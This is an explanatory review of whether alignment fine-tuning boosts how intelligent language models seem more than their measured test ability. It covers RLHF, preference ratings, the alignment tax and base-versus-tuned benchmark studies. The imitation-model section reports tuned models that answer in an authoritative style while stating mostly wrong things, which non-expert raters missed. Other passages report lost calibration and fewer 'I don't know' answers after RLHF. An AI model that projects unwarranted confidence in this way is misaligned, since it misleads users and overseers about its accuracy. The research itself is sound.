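# Does alignment fine-tuning raise perceived intelligence more than measured capability?

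## The claim, and the quantities it compares

Alignment fine-tuning is the stage of training that turns a language model from a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. It also gives the model its tone and manner. A recurring claim is that this stage improves a model's reputation more than its ability, so that people think the tuned model is much cleverer than the untuned one even though its scores on objective tests change little. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a blunter version, that post-training (all training after the text-prediction stage) is "just for vibes". He calls this an error that the field had to overcome in 2023 and that many observers still make. Whether the milder claim holds depends on how we define ability and reputation, and on how we compare a change in one with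 a change in the other.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Developers first train a network to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of one, across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies, much as a page on the internet might. Lambert illustrates this with the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush and then moves through other topics, including John McCain's Senate seat and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same base model, replies: "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006." It then adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

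The standard recipe for turning a base model into a tuned one comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team at OpenAI tuned GPT-3, a base model, to produce InstructGPT. In the first step, instruction tuning, 40 contractors wrote good responses to requests, and the team trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such responses. The model still learns by predicting the next token at this stage, but every example is now a request followed by a suitable reply.

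The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, across 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will approve. It gives each answer a score r. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, writes the rule that ties scores to choices as

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

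The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal and close to 1 when the lead is large.

The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which used another 31,000 prompts without human-written or ranked answers. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model drifts from its instruction-tuned starting point, because the reward model only approximates human approval and optimizing too much against it makes the answers worse. Instruction tuning teaches the model one particular response, token by token, while RLHF works on whole answers and also makes answers that people dislike less likely.

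Alignment fine-tuning produces a model with an assistant persona, a settled character, tone and way of answering. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the aim at this stage is to produce "outputs that humans will like and find useful" rather than to keep imitating raw web text. Much of the dispute is about how much people's liking for an output differs from its usefulness.

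Most developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programs that must pass a set of tests. The reward depends directly on correctness, with no reward model, so this training is aimed directly at test performance. It belongs to post-training but not to alignment fine-tuning as the claim uses the term. The two are hard to separate in practice because nearly every current assistant has had both. One example is Tülu 3, the model for which Lambert and his co-workers coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". A comparison between a base model and a finished product therefore mixes the effects of both kinds of training.

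### What tests measure and what people judge

Measured capability is the share of tasks with known answers that a model gets right under a stated test procedure. The procedure matters especially for base models, which may continue a prompt without answering it. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) includes an example from Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI. A user who asks GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old may get text about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because a web page containing that request might go on to list others like it. InstructGPT returns a sentence about people going to the Moon and taking pictures. Testers usually put a few solved examples before the question, so that a base model is more likely to continue the text with an answer. This is one form of elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has.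 Without it, a base model's test score partly reflects whether the model attempted an answer at all.

An examiner checking only for the right name would give both models full marks on the question about 2006, but almost any reader would prefer the second answer.

Perceived intelligence is how competent people judge a model to be from its answers or from talking with it. Researchers often measure it with a short questionnaire, commonly part of the Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009 for use with robots. This part asks people to rate a system on five five-point scales: incompetent to competent, ignorant to knowledgeable, irresponsible to responsible, unintelligent to intelligent, and foolish to sensible. The score is quick to collect, and the five items tend to rise and fall together. But "responsible" and "sensible" describe character as much as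 intellect, so a careful, courteous persona could raise the score even if nobody thought the model any better at solving problems. The scale also has no correct value, so a mean of 4 out of 5 is neither too high nor too low until someone ties it to a prediction, such as how many questions the model will get right.

Studies of how people respond to AI use several other measures too, and often discuss them as if they were the same thing.

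The most common measure of perceived intelligence is which of two answers people prefer. On the website that *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, votes for the better one, and only then learns which models they were. The winning answer may still be poor, and the vote doesn't record why the voter chose it. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation framework from Stanford, gives the example of two replies about smelly gym shoes, one two sentences long and the other offering seven pieces of advice with reasons. A reader could choose the long one for its detail or the short one for its economy. The framework's raters scored four models on five separate criteria, and the top model depended on the criterion. GPT-4 came out best overall, while an early version of Anthropic's Claude led on understandability and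 harmlessness.

Judging whether an answer is correct is a different kind of judgment, and the only one in common use that can be plainly wrong. Judges make an error when they accept an answer that is wrong according to the answer key. Their false positive rate is the share of wrong answers they accept as right.

Rated competence, which the Godspeed items measure, is a judgment of the system as a whole rather than of a single answer. Human-likeness concerns whether the system seems like a person, with a personality or intentions of its own. Trust is a willingness to rely on the system. Researchers commonly divide it into beliefs about the system's ability, its integrity and its benevolence, which is whether it seems to care about the user's interests.

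*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured the last three of these judgments in the same people, 270 American Reddit users who saw a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI panel beside it. Perceived intelligence averaged 3.84 out of 5, while agreement that the assistant was like a person averaged 2.61 out of 7. The two judgments correlated at 0.38. Perceived intelligence correlated more strongly with belief in the assistant's ability (0.65) than with belief in its integrity (0.52) or benevolence (0.49). Human-likeness correlated only weakly with belief in its ability (0.27).

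In the same experiment, visible signs of capability did not reliably raise perceived intelligence. Some participants saw a panel with three functions and others a panel with one. The larger panel made the assistant seem more versatile, but its effect on perceived intelligence was small and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A short rationale for the assistant's output had no detectable effect on perceived intelligence either. Participants read fixed text and did not ask their own questions, so the study is weak evidence about the effects of a long conversation. Still, its results make it risky to treat a rise in one judgment, such as versatility, as evidence of a rise in another, such as intelligence.

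### The argument in three premises

The case that alignment fine-tuning inflates a model's apparent intelligence rests on three premises.

1. Alignment fine-tuning leaves measured capability roughly where it was.
2. It raises people's judgments of the model.
3. Greater usefulness does not account for that rise.

The first two are enough for the literal claim that perception rises more than capability, provided the two changes are comparable. The third is needed to show that people are misjudging capability, because they may otherwise be noticing a real improvement that the tests leave out.

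OpenAI made an early argument for premise 1 in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), its announcement of InstructGPT. OpenAI said that the fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach through prompting. It reasoned that the tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, which left little room to teach the model anything new. This argument is suggestive but not decisive, because a small amount of training can change a model's behavior a great deal. The announcement also reported a loss on some academic tests, an "alignment tax", which OpenAI reduced by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data. Premise 1 therefore has to allow for both gains and losses in capability.

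*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the idea more exact. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance, and examines how much shorter that program becomes when it can call on a trained model. With a base model, strong performance is possible but often requires a program of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte can be enough. Whether this supports premise 1 depends on the test procedure. Post-training has added a good deal if capability means what a plain request produces, but the ability was already there if capability means the best result that a determined tester could extract.

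Lambert accepts that light post-training recipes are elicitation but doubts that the heaviest ones are. DeepSeek R1, which made training on checkable answers famous, used 147,000 GPU hours for that training, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. Frontier developers have since raised that proportion. This is a strong objection to the view that post-training as a whole is cosmetic, but it does not affect premise 1 as worded, which excludes training on checkable answers.

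Premise 2 is almost guaranteed to hold for preference, because RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. OpenAI's labelers, for example, preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. RLHF doesn't guarantee that people will also find the tuned model more competent, more human or more trustworthy, or that they will believe more of its wrong answers, so each of these effects needs its own evidence.

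Premise 3 is the hardest to settle, because it needs a definition of usefulness that does not reduce to approval. Leike's Moon example shows why, since a child gains nothing from a digression on relativity, and a parent who rates InstructGPT's sentence above it has made no mistake. The premise is false by definition if usefulness means whatever people like, and too easily true if it means only the number of correct facts, because most of what tuning improves would then not count as useful. Lambert argues that style should partly count as useful, because how a text presents information affects how well readers take it in. He contrasts a one-sentence reply about sleeping better with a longer one, divided into things to do tonight and daily habits. The longer reply is more polished, but it also contains more advice, in an order that a tired person could follow.

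Preference votes alone cannot separate the two explanations. An experiment can partly solve this by keeping the content and correctness of answers fixed and varying only their manner. A study can also measure people's beliefs about whether answers are correct, which can be checked against an answer key.

### Why "more than" needs a common scale

Test scores come in percentages of correct answers. Preferences usually come as ratings, which researchers compute from many votes with the Bradley–Terry model. The model gives each contestant a single number R and assumes that the difference between two numbers fixes the chance of a win:

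P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Suppose model A has a rating of 1100 and model B a rating of 1000. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/(1 + 0.56) is about 0.64, so with a 100-point lead A should take about 64% of the votes. A 200-point lead gives about 76%, and a 400-point lead about 91%.

Arena, the organization behind Chatbot Arena, counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, so a 64% share doesn't necessarily mean that 64 out of 100 voters chose A outright. It first used the Elo system from chess, which updates a player's rating after every game and gives recent games more weight. It then switched to Bradley–Terry, which fits all the votes at once and assumes that a model's strength stays fixed. This assumption suits most models better than chess players, though a company can change a hosted model without notice.

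The size of a rating point is arbitrary, and only differences between ratings carry information. The constant 400 comes from chess. The US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of a class of players, and Arpad Elo fitted his formula to that convention, according to the University at Buffalo's course notes *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024). In a later technical post, Arena describes multiplying its fitted coefficients by 400 and adding 1000 as "purely cosmetic". Zhang and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, whose rating at the time was 1162. That rating placed GPT-4 above lower-rated models, but one could not tell from it whether GPT-4 made things up 1% of the time or 50%.

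The reward model uses the same formula in different units, with one unit of r equal to about 174 rating points. RLHF therefore directly optimizes the kind of quantity that preference ratings measure, though the judges and questions differ.

If tuning raises a model's rating by 100 points and its mathematics test score by 3 percentage points, we can't tell which gain is larger without converting them to a common scale. There are three reasonable ways to do this.

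A researcher can rank a set of models by test score and again by preference rating, then count how many places the tuned model climbs in each ranking. This method needs no units, and stretching either scale doesn't change the result. But it is crude, because a trivial gain can move a model up ten places where models are close together, while a large gain can leave its rank unchanged where they are far apart.

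Equivalent model size is a more vivid measure. It is the size an untuned model would need to match the tuned model's rating or its test score. Suppose tuning a small model raises its rating to that of an untuned model a hundred times larger, but raises its test score only to that of one twice its size. Perception has then gained more, and both gains are in the same unit. The measure's weakness is that it depends on how quickly untuned models improve with size. Ouyang and colleagues open their paper by observing that making a model bigger does not in itself make it better at following a user's intent. If ratings rise slowly with size while test scores rise quickly, a modest gain in rating will translate into an enormous equivalent size. Part of the hundredfold figure would then reflect how little size improves an untuned model's rating. If no untuned model reaches the tuned model's rating,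 the method gives only a lower limit on equivalent size.

The third candidate is the fraction of a gap closed between two reference models. Take a weaker assistant that scores 60% on a test and has a rating of 1000, and a stronger one at 80% and 1200. Suppose that tuning moves a third model from 66% to 68% on the test and from 1050 to 1150 in rating. Tuning has then closed a tenth of the gap in measured capability and half of the gap in preference. Arena's cosmetic rescaling doesn't affect these fractions, because it stretches the gain and the gap equally, but the choice of references does. If voters liked the stronger assistant's style so much that its rating stood at 1400, the same tuning would close only a quarter of the preference gap. The references should therefore have had similar alignment fine-tuning and differ mainly in ability. Otherwise, the preference gap between them will already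 include the effect being measured.

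## How far alignment fine-tuning changes measured capability

The direct way to test the first premise is to give a model the same exam before and after tuning and subtract one score from the other. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax in this way:

Δ = Φ(θ_pre; D) − Φ(θ_safe; D).

Here Φ is the score on a set of tests D, θ_pre is the pretrained model, and θ_safe is the same model after alignment. A positive Δ is a loss of measured capability and a negative Δ is a gain. The formula doesn't specify how the tester asks the questions and reads the answers, and researchers who made different choices have reached opposite conclusions.

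### Early results

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that modest alignment measures did not compromise the performance of large models. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), also at Anthropic, tested full RLHF on models of several sizes in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They averaged accuracy over seven standard tests of general knowledge, science and everyday reasoning. Small models became less accurate after RLHF. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) became more accurate in zero-shot testing, where the prompt contains no solved examples, and stayed about the same in few-shot testing, where it contains several.

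If RLHF had taught the large models new facts or skills, the gain should have appeared both with and without examples in the prompt. Because it disappears when the prompt contains examples, RLHF seems more likely to have drawn out abilities the base models already had, as the examples do.

DeepMind found a similarly small loss of capability with Sparrow, a dialogue agent that Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They started from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model, with a hand-written prompt that showed it how to behave in a conversation. RLHF then lowered its score by a negligible amount on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and not at all on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. But accuracy fell from 87% to 65% on ambiguous questions about social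 stereotypes, where the right answer is that one cannot know, mainly because the tuned agent had become much less likely to answer "I don't know".

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which tested the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams written for people. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam abilities came mainly from pretraining. This is strong evidence for premise 1 because it compares two versions of the same model, a leading one at the time. But the test also favors the premise, because a multiple-choice answer is only a letter and can't show most of what tuning does to an answer.

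RLHF did change two other results in the same report. It greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, although OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF data contained any of the test's questions. It also damaged the model's calibration, which is the match between its confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers a probability of 80% each, about 80 should be right. Base GPT-4 came close to this standard on a subset of MMLU, and the tuned version was much further from it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a general effect of instruction tuning and RLHF, even when accuracy improves, and attributes it partly to scoring rules. Most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so even a blind guess among four options scores better on average, at a quarter of a mark.

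### Why recent comparisons disagree

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) reported much larger differences, in favor of base models. They tested eight pairs of base and tuned models, with up to a trillion parameters, on tests that included GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The scores below are pass@20, the percentage of problems a model answered correctly at least once in 20 attempts.

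| Model | Zero-shot, base | Zero-shot, tuned | Eight examples, base | Eight examples, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-3B | 56.71 | 61.86 | 73.92 | 81.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.65 | 67.93 | 92.95 | 96.06 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.82 | 58.15 | 95.37 | 91.51 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.86 | 67.63 | 97.88 | 95.83 |

Llama3-70B scored 32.67 points lower in the zero-shot test after tuning. It had not lost the ability to solve these problems, because eight solved examples raised the tuned model's score by 33 points without any further training. The zero-shot scores are also hard to believe as a ranking of mathematical ability. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B scored 86.50%, which is 28 points above the tuned Llama3-70B, a model with more than a hundred times as many parameters.

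Much of the gap probably comes from the way Munjal and colleagues generated the 20 attempts. They made the base models start each attempt with a different first token, which produced 20 distinct lines of reasoning. They sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, a setting at which a model almost always picks its likeliest next token, so the 20 attempts would have been nearly identical. Pass@20 rewards variety. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

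pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one correct answer in 20 attempts counts as success, a model that is right 10% of the time scores 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, when its attempts are independent, but 10% when they are all the same. The authors left a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

The tuned and base models also answered in different formats. A tuned model had to put its reasoning and its answer into separate fields of JSON, a strict data format. A base model could write freely, and a small helper model picked out its answer. The scores also depended on the marking program. On Math-500, a set of harder problems, one program put the base version of Qwen3-14B 10.8 points ahead of the tuned version, while another put it 0.8 points ahead. One of the programs treated two ways of typesetting ¼ as different numbers. The paper's results on clinical calculations deserve little weight, because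 the zero-shot scores of two different 3-billion-parameter base models are identical in six of seven categories, which suggests an error in the table.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite ranking. It compares five pairs of base and tuned models on their knowledge of real-world statistical distributions, and the tuned model matched or beat its base model in every pair. On several tasks, the base model scored zero and the tuned model scored above zero. The tuned model may have known more, or the base model may never have given a usable answer.

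### How a right answer can score zero

For example, a test might ask how many pens there are in seven packs of twelve. The marking program would read the number after the last set of four hash signs, which GSM8K uses to introduce a final answer.

The base model correctly works out that 7 × 12 = 84 and writes 84 after the hash signs. But a page of arithmetic exercises usually has more than one, so the model goes on to invent a question about five boxes of ten pencils and writes 50 after another set of hash signs. The program reads 50 and marks the answer wrong. On the next question, the model writes "84 pens" in an ordinary sentence and stops, but the program finds no hash signs and marks this wrong too.

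Suppose the base model does the arithmetic correctly on 80 of 100 questions, but keeps writing after the answer on 40 of them and omits the hash signs on another 15, so it scores 25%. A tuned model with the same arithmetic ability that always stops and always uses the hash signs scores 80%. Tuning appears to have added 55 points, but none of them come from better arithmetic. A tester could recover most of them from the base model by showing it a few solved examples in the right format and cutting off its output after the first answer.

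Researchers who test base models take precautions against this. Munjal and colleagues instructed their helper model to extract only the first final answer and ignore any further questions in the text. The penalty can also affect a model that has learned to behave as an assistant. When Glaese and colleagues asked their conversation-prompted Chinchilla the stereotype questions with no examples, it declined to answer any of them, and they had to add five solved examples to get a meaningful score.

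Premise 1 therefore looks much better in few-shot tests than in zero-shot tests in the chat format.

### Losses that remain under the same procedure

Some losses remain when the tester treats both models alike. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) describes an entry in a competition where a model must supply facts from memory, such as the area of a lake or the city where someone died. The base version of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored 0.684 out of 1 when given unfinished sentences to complete. The tuned version scored 0.568 through its chat interface, even with solved examples and a separate check on each answer.

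That comparison changes both the model and how the questions are asked. When the two researchers ran the same sentence-completion system on both versions, the base model still led by 0.085, about three quarters of the original gap. The loss was also 0.085 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but only 0.016 for Mistral-Nemo and zero for Gemma 2 27B. The loss seems to depend on the developer's training recipe, and four pairs of models are too few to show how common such a loss is.

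Khalil and Mourad also sampled repeated answers to 100 questions about area. Base Gemma 3 27B gave the right answer at least once for 95% of the questions, and the tuned version did so for 69%. For Gemma 2 27B, the figure fell only from 82% to 77%. Khalil and Mourad infer that the tuned Gemma 3 forgot facts it had learned. Their test doesn't quite establish this, because they drew only 8 to 12 answers for each wording of a question, which is enough to show that a right answer has become rare but not that the fact is gone from the network.

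Other studies isolate preference tuning, the stage in which developers train an already usable model on people's choices between answers. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports eight training runs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The average loss was 0.55 points on extracting information (too small to detect), 3.52 points on writing JSON, and 30.16 points on a routing task. Losses tended to be larger on tasks whose output format was less like the preference data.

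The effect also depends on the preference data. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), training on one popular dataset raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score from 40.62% to 41.78% on MMLU and from 38.14% to 43.60% on a science test. Training on a dataset of preferences about code lowered the same model's score slightly on MMLU and by two points on graduate-level science questions.

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for adjusting the strength of alignment. Increasing the strength raised two models' TruthfulQA scores by about five and seven points and changed their MMLU scores by at most about two points. Their GSM8K scores fell from 57.01% to 54.74% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 82.22% to 65.50% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

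Tuning can also weaken abilities that ordinary benchmarks don't cover. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models predicted people's behavior better than their tuned counterparts in almost every comparison, though the average difference was small. So premise 1 fairly describes large models' average scores on tests of knowledge, when the tester takes care to elicit the base model's answers. It doesn't hold for every ability, because tuning strengthens some and weakens others.

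### Added or elicited

Where scores do rise, the gain could be a new ability or easier access to an old one. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied this by testing how little training could turn a base model into something like an assistant. An AI judge compared each alternative's answers with those of a model given ordinary instruction tuning on 1,030 examples, correcting for length, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The untuned Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of the time.

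In one experiment, researchers trained the model on only the 1,030 responses, without the requests. This data doesn't show which response answers which request, yet the model's win rate rose to 43.3%. The base model could already match responses to requests. Given a request and two good responses, it assigned a higher probability to the one that belonged to the request 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned model. It didn't produce such responses on its own because it assigned even higher probabilities to other kinds of text.

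They then trained the same base model only on poems, each paired with its title. It won 22.9% of the time, and it could answer in ordinary prose when asked how the US states got their names. Training on chess games had no such effect, and the model answered nearly everything with chess moves.

Finally, they adjusted the base model's word probabilities with three hand-written rules, without any training. One made the end of the answer steadily more likely as the answer grew longer, another penalized repetition, and the third raised or lowered the probability of 15 particular tokens. With all three rules, the model's win rate was 24.4%. Removing the rule about ending lowered it to 10.4%, a larger drop than removing either of the others caused, so ending answers at the right point is a large part of what makes a base model look like an assistant.

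This is good evidence that basic instruction following is elicited rather than taught. It is weaker evidence about test scores, because Hewitt and colleagues had answers judged for quality but did not check their accuracy. The 24% win rate also suggests that real tuning adds a good deal more.

The distinction between base and tuned models is becoming harder to draw, because "base" models increasingly contain some of what tuning used to add. The Allen Institute for AI put instruction data and step-by-step reasoning examples into the later stages of base training for its recent open models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) goes further and adds alignment data during pretraining, which lowered benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points on average. A small difference between a current base model and its assistant may partly reflect how much tuning-style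 training the developer did before tuning officially began.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Training on problems with checkable answers changes scores much more. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied it directly to Qwen3-4B-Base, without instruction tuning first, so their result doesn't mix the effects of the two. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the share of correct attempts rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the easier MATH-500, it rose from 71.1% to 84.4%.

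Ettinger and colleagues trained their reasoning model first to imitate examples, then on preference data, then on tasks with checkable answers, and saw gains at each stage. They built the preference data partly to extend the model's reasoning, so even a stage that looks like alignment fine-tuning can be meant to improve capability.

Researchers disagree about whether training on checkable answers creates new ability. Skeptics rely on pass@k with large k, which counts a problem as solved if any of a model's many attempts is correct. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that a tuned model leads when each model gets one attempt, but that the base model catches up when both get very many. On this view, the training makes a model reliably produce solutions that it could already find occasionally. The tuned model may also lose some of the rarer solutions, because its attempts become more alike. But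 lucky guesses can raise pass@k scores when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes hit the right one by chance.

To find where in an answer the gain arises, Zhang, Lu and colleagues had the base model write but substituted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. Replacing about 4% of tokens recovered 90.5% of the improvement on AIME. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% even with no other change. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model with substitutions solved 67.5% of problems and the trained model 61.4%, which fits the skeptics' point that training reduces variety.

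The small number of nudges given to the base model understates the trained model's contribution, because the trained model had to choose them and each one altered everything that followed. Answers became nearly twice as long. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak program may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but finding the other 5% may still take most of the skill. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait", which the trained model often uses when it checks its work, but the rules did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices.

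*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts much of the skeptical evidence but attributes it to the standard method. That method samples a group of attempts at each problem and reinforces the correct ones, so the model learns nothing from problems beyond its reach, where every attempt fails. The paper argues that a curriculum can overcome this and push the model past the limits of its base. If so, the base model's ceiling is a limit only of the standard method. Experiments on small open models cannot show how far the leading developers' much longer training runs go beyond that ceiling. Under either account, a user who asks once is about twice as likely to get a right answer to an AIME problem from the trained 4-billion-parameter model as from its base.

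## Human preference and benchmark scores on the same models

Researchers need human judgments and benchmark scores for the same models to compare changes in perceived intelligence with changes in capability, but few studies have both. Those that do show that human preference can rise while benchmark scores do not change, but the two often rise together, especially when a model is first learning to answer questions.

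### InstructGPT

OpenAI's labelers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. They did so even when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues also ran standard tests on every size of model, with solved examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
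| HellaSwag (common sense, % correct) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension, F1) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage, F1) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 |

F1 and BLEU both measure how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer. On every test, the small InstructGPT scored within four points of the untuned model of its own size. It scored 11 to 23 points below the large GPT-3, even though labelers preferred it to that model, which is more than 100 times its size.

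Labelers preferred InstructGPT partly because GPT-3 is hard to prompt. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for a good prompt. At 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had the special prompt. These win rates correspond to leads of about 300 and 155 rating points, so the prompt removed roughly half of the advantage.

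RLHF on its own damaged the large model's test scores. Its F1 on SQuADv2 fell from 69.8 to 52.0, and its BLEU score for translation fell from 39.9 to 26.6. OpenAI's repair was to keep the model practicing its original task during RLHF. The training then aimed to increase

reward − β × drift + γ × log-probability of pretraining text,

where drift is the distance from the instruction-tuned starting point, and β and γ set the weight of each term. With the last term included, SQuADv2 recovered to 69.9 and translation to 36.8. On the small model, the team also tried dropping that term and making β up to a hundred times larger, which did not undo the losses.

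Adding the pretraining text to repair the loss raised reading comprehension by 18 points, but labelers' preferences changed little because they seldom saw tasks on which the loss would show. About 57% of the requests they judged asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% asked for classification or answers to factual questions.

OpenAI also tuned two other copies of GPT-3 on large collections of standard language tasks, the kind used in benchmarks. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to one copy 78% of the time and to the other 79%.

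InstructGPT was more useful than GPT-3 in ways that the tests in the table don't measure. When a request supplied a text and asked for a summary or an answer based on it, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also followed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often. The InstructGPT results are therefore strong evidence that preference can rise without higher test scores, but they provide little evidence that the labelers were mistaken in their extra preference for it.

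### Models that imitate ChatGPT

A mistake seems more likely in the case that Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues examined in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). In early 2023, several groups had tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that the models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. The Berkeley team trained its own imitations from base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. This is instruction tuning with good responses written by a stronger model.

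They then showed 71 crowd workers unlabeled pairs of answers to 255 requests, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. They rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's. That figure includes ties, so it does not mean that the imitation won most comparisons, but it is still a strong result for a 13-billion-parameter model.

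On tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the imitations did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, tuning improved the score only when the training data resembled the test. The 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20 and ChatGPT scored 31. Training the base model on the broad collection of conversations lowered its score to 15, while training it on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers raised its score to 27, which closed 64% of the gap with ChatGPT.

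Broad training taught the model to write like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation model 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement-learning method improves on another, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but almost all of its statements were wrong.

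Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowd workers without expertise or much time missed such errors. The researchers had excluded programming requests because the workers could not review the answers reliably, so the workers never saw one of the areas where the imitation models were weak.

The ratings did reflect ability in one respect, because both they and the test scores rose with the size of the base model. The ratings stayed flat as the team added more imitation data. The workers never rated the untuned models, so the study shows how close the imitation models came to ChatGPT in the workers' judgment, but not how much tuning changed that judgment.

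### AI judges and human judges in the Tülu study

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) compared many more kinds of tuning data. They tuned LLaMA, Meta's family of base models, on 12 public datasets and on two mixtures of them, and called the models trained on the broader mixture Tülu. GPT-4 then judged each model's answers to 805 requests against those of an older OpenAI model.

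Among the 14 versions with 13 billion parameters, the one trained on Flan V2, a collection of language tasks, had the highest MMLU score, 50.6%, but won only 3.2% of its comparisons when GPT-4 was the judge. The version trained on ShareGPT, a set of conversations that users had shared, scored 49.3% on MMLU and won 70.5%.

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. In the published scores for the 14 versions, win rate has a rank correlation of 0.00 with MMLU and 0.83 with the programming test, so whether preference follows capability depends a good deal on which capability is measured. Win rate also has an ordinary (non-rank) correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in an answer.

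According to the paper's abstract, human preferences also failed to reflect the differences that benchmarks exposed, but its human results support this claim less well. Eighteen researchers and students judged answers to 332 requests. They put the 65-billion-parameter Tülu above the 7-billion-parameter version and below ChatGPT, as the benchmarks did.

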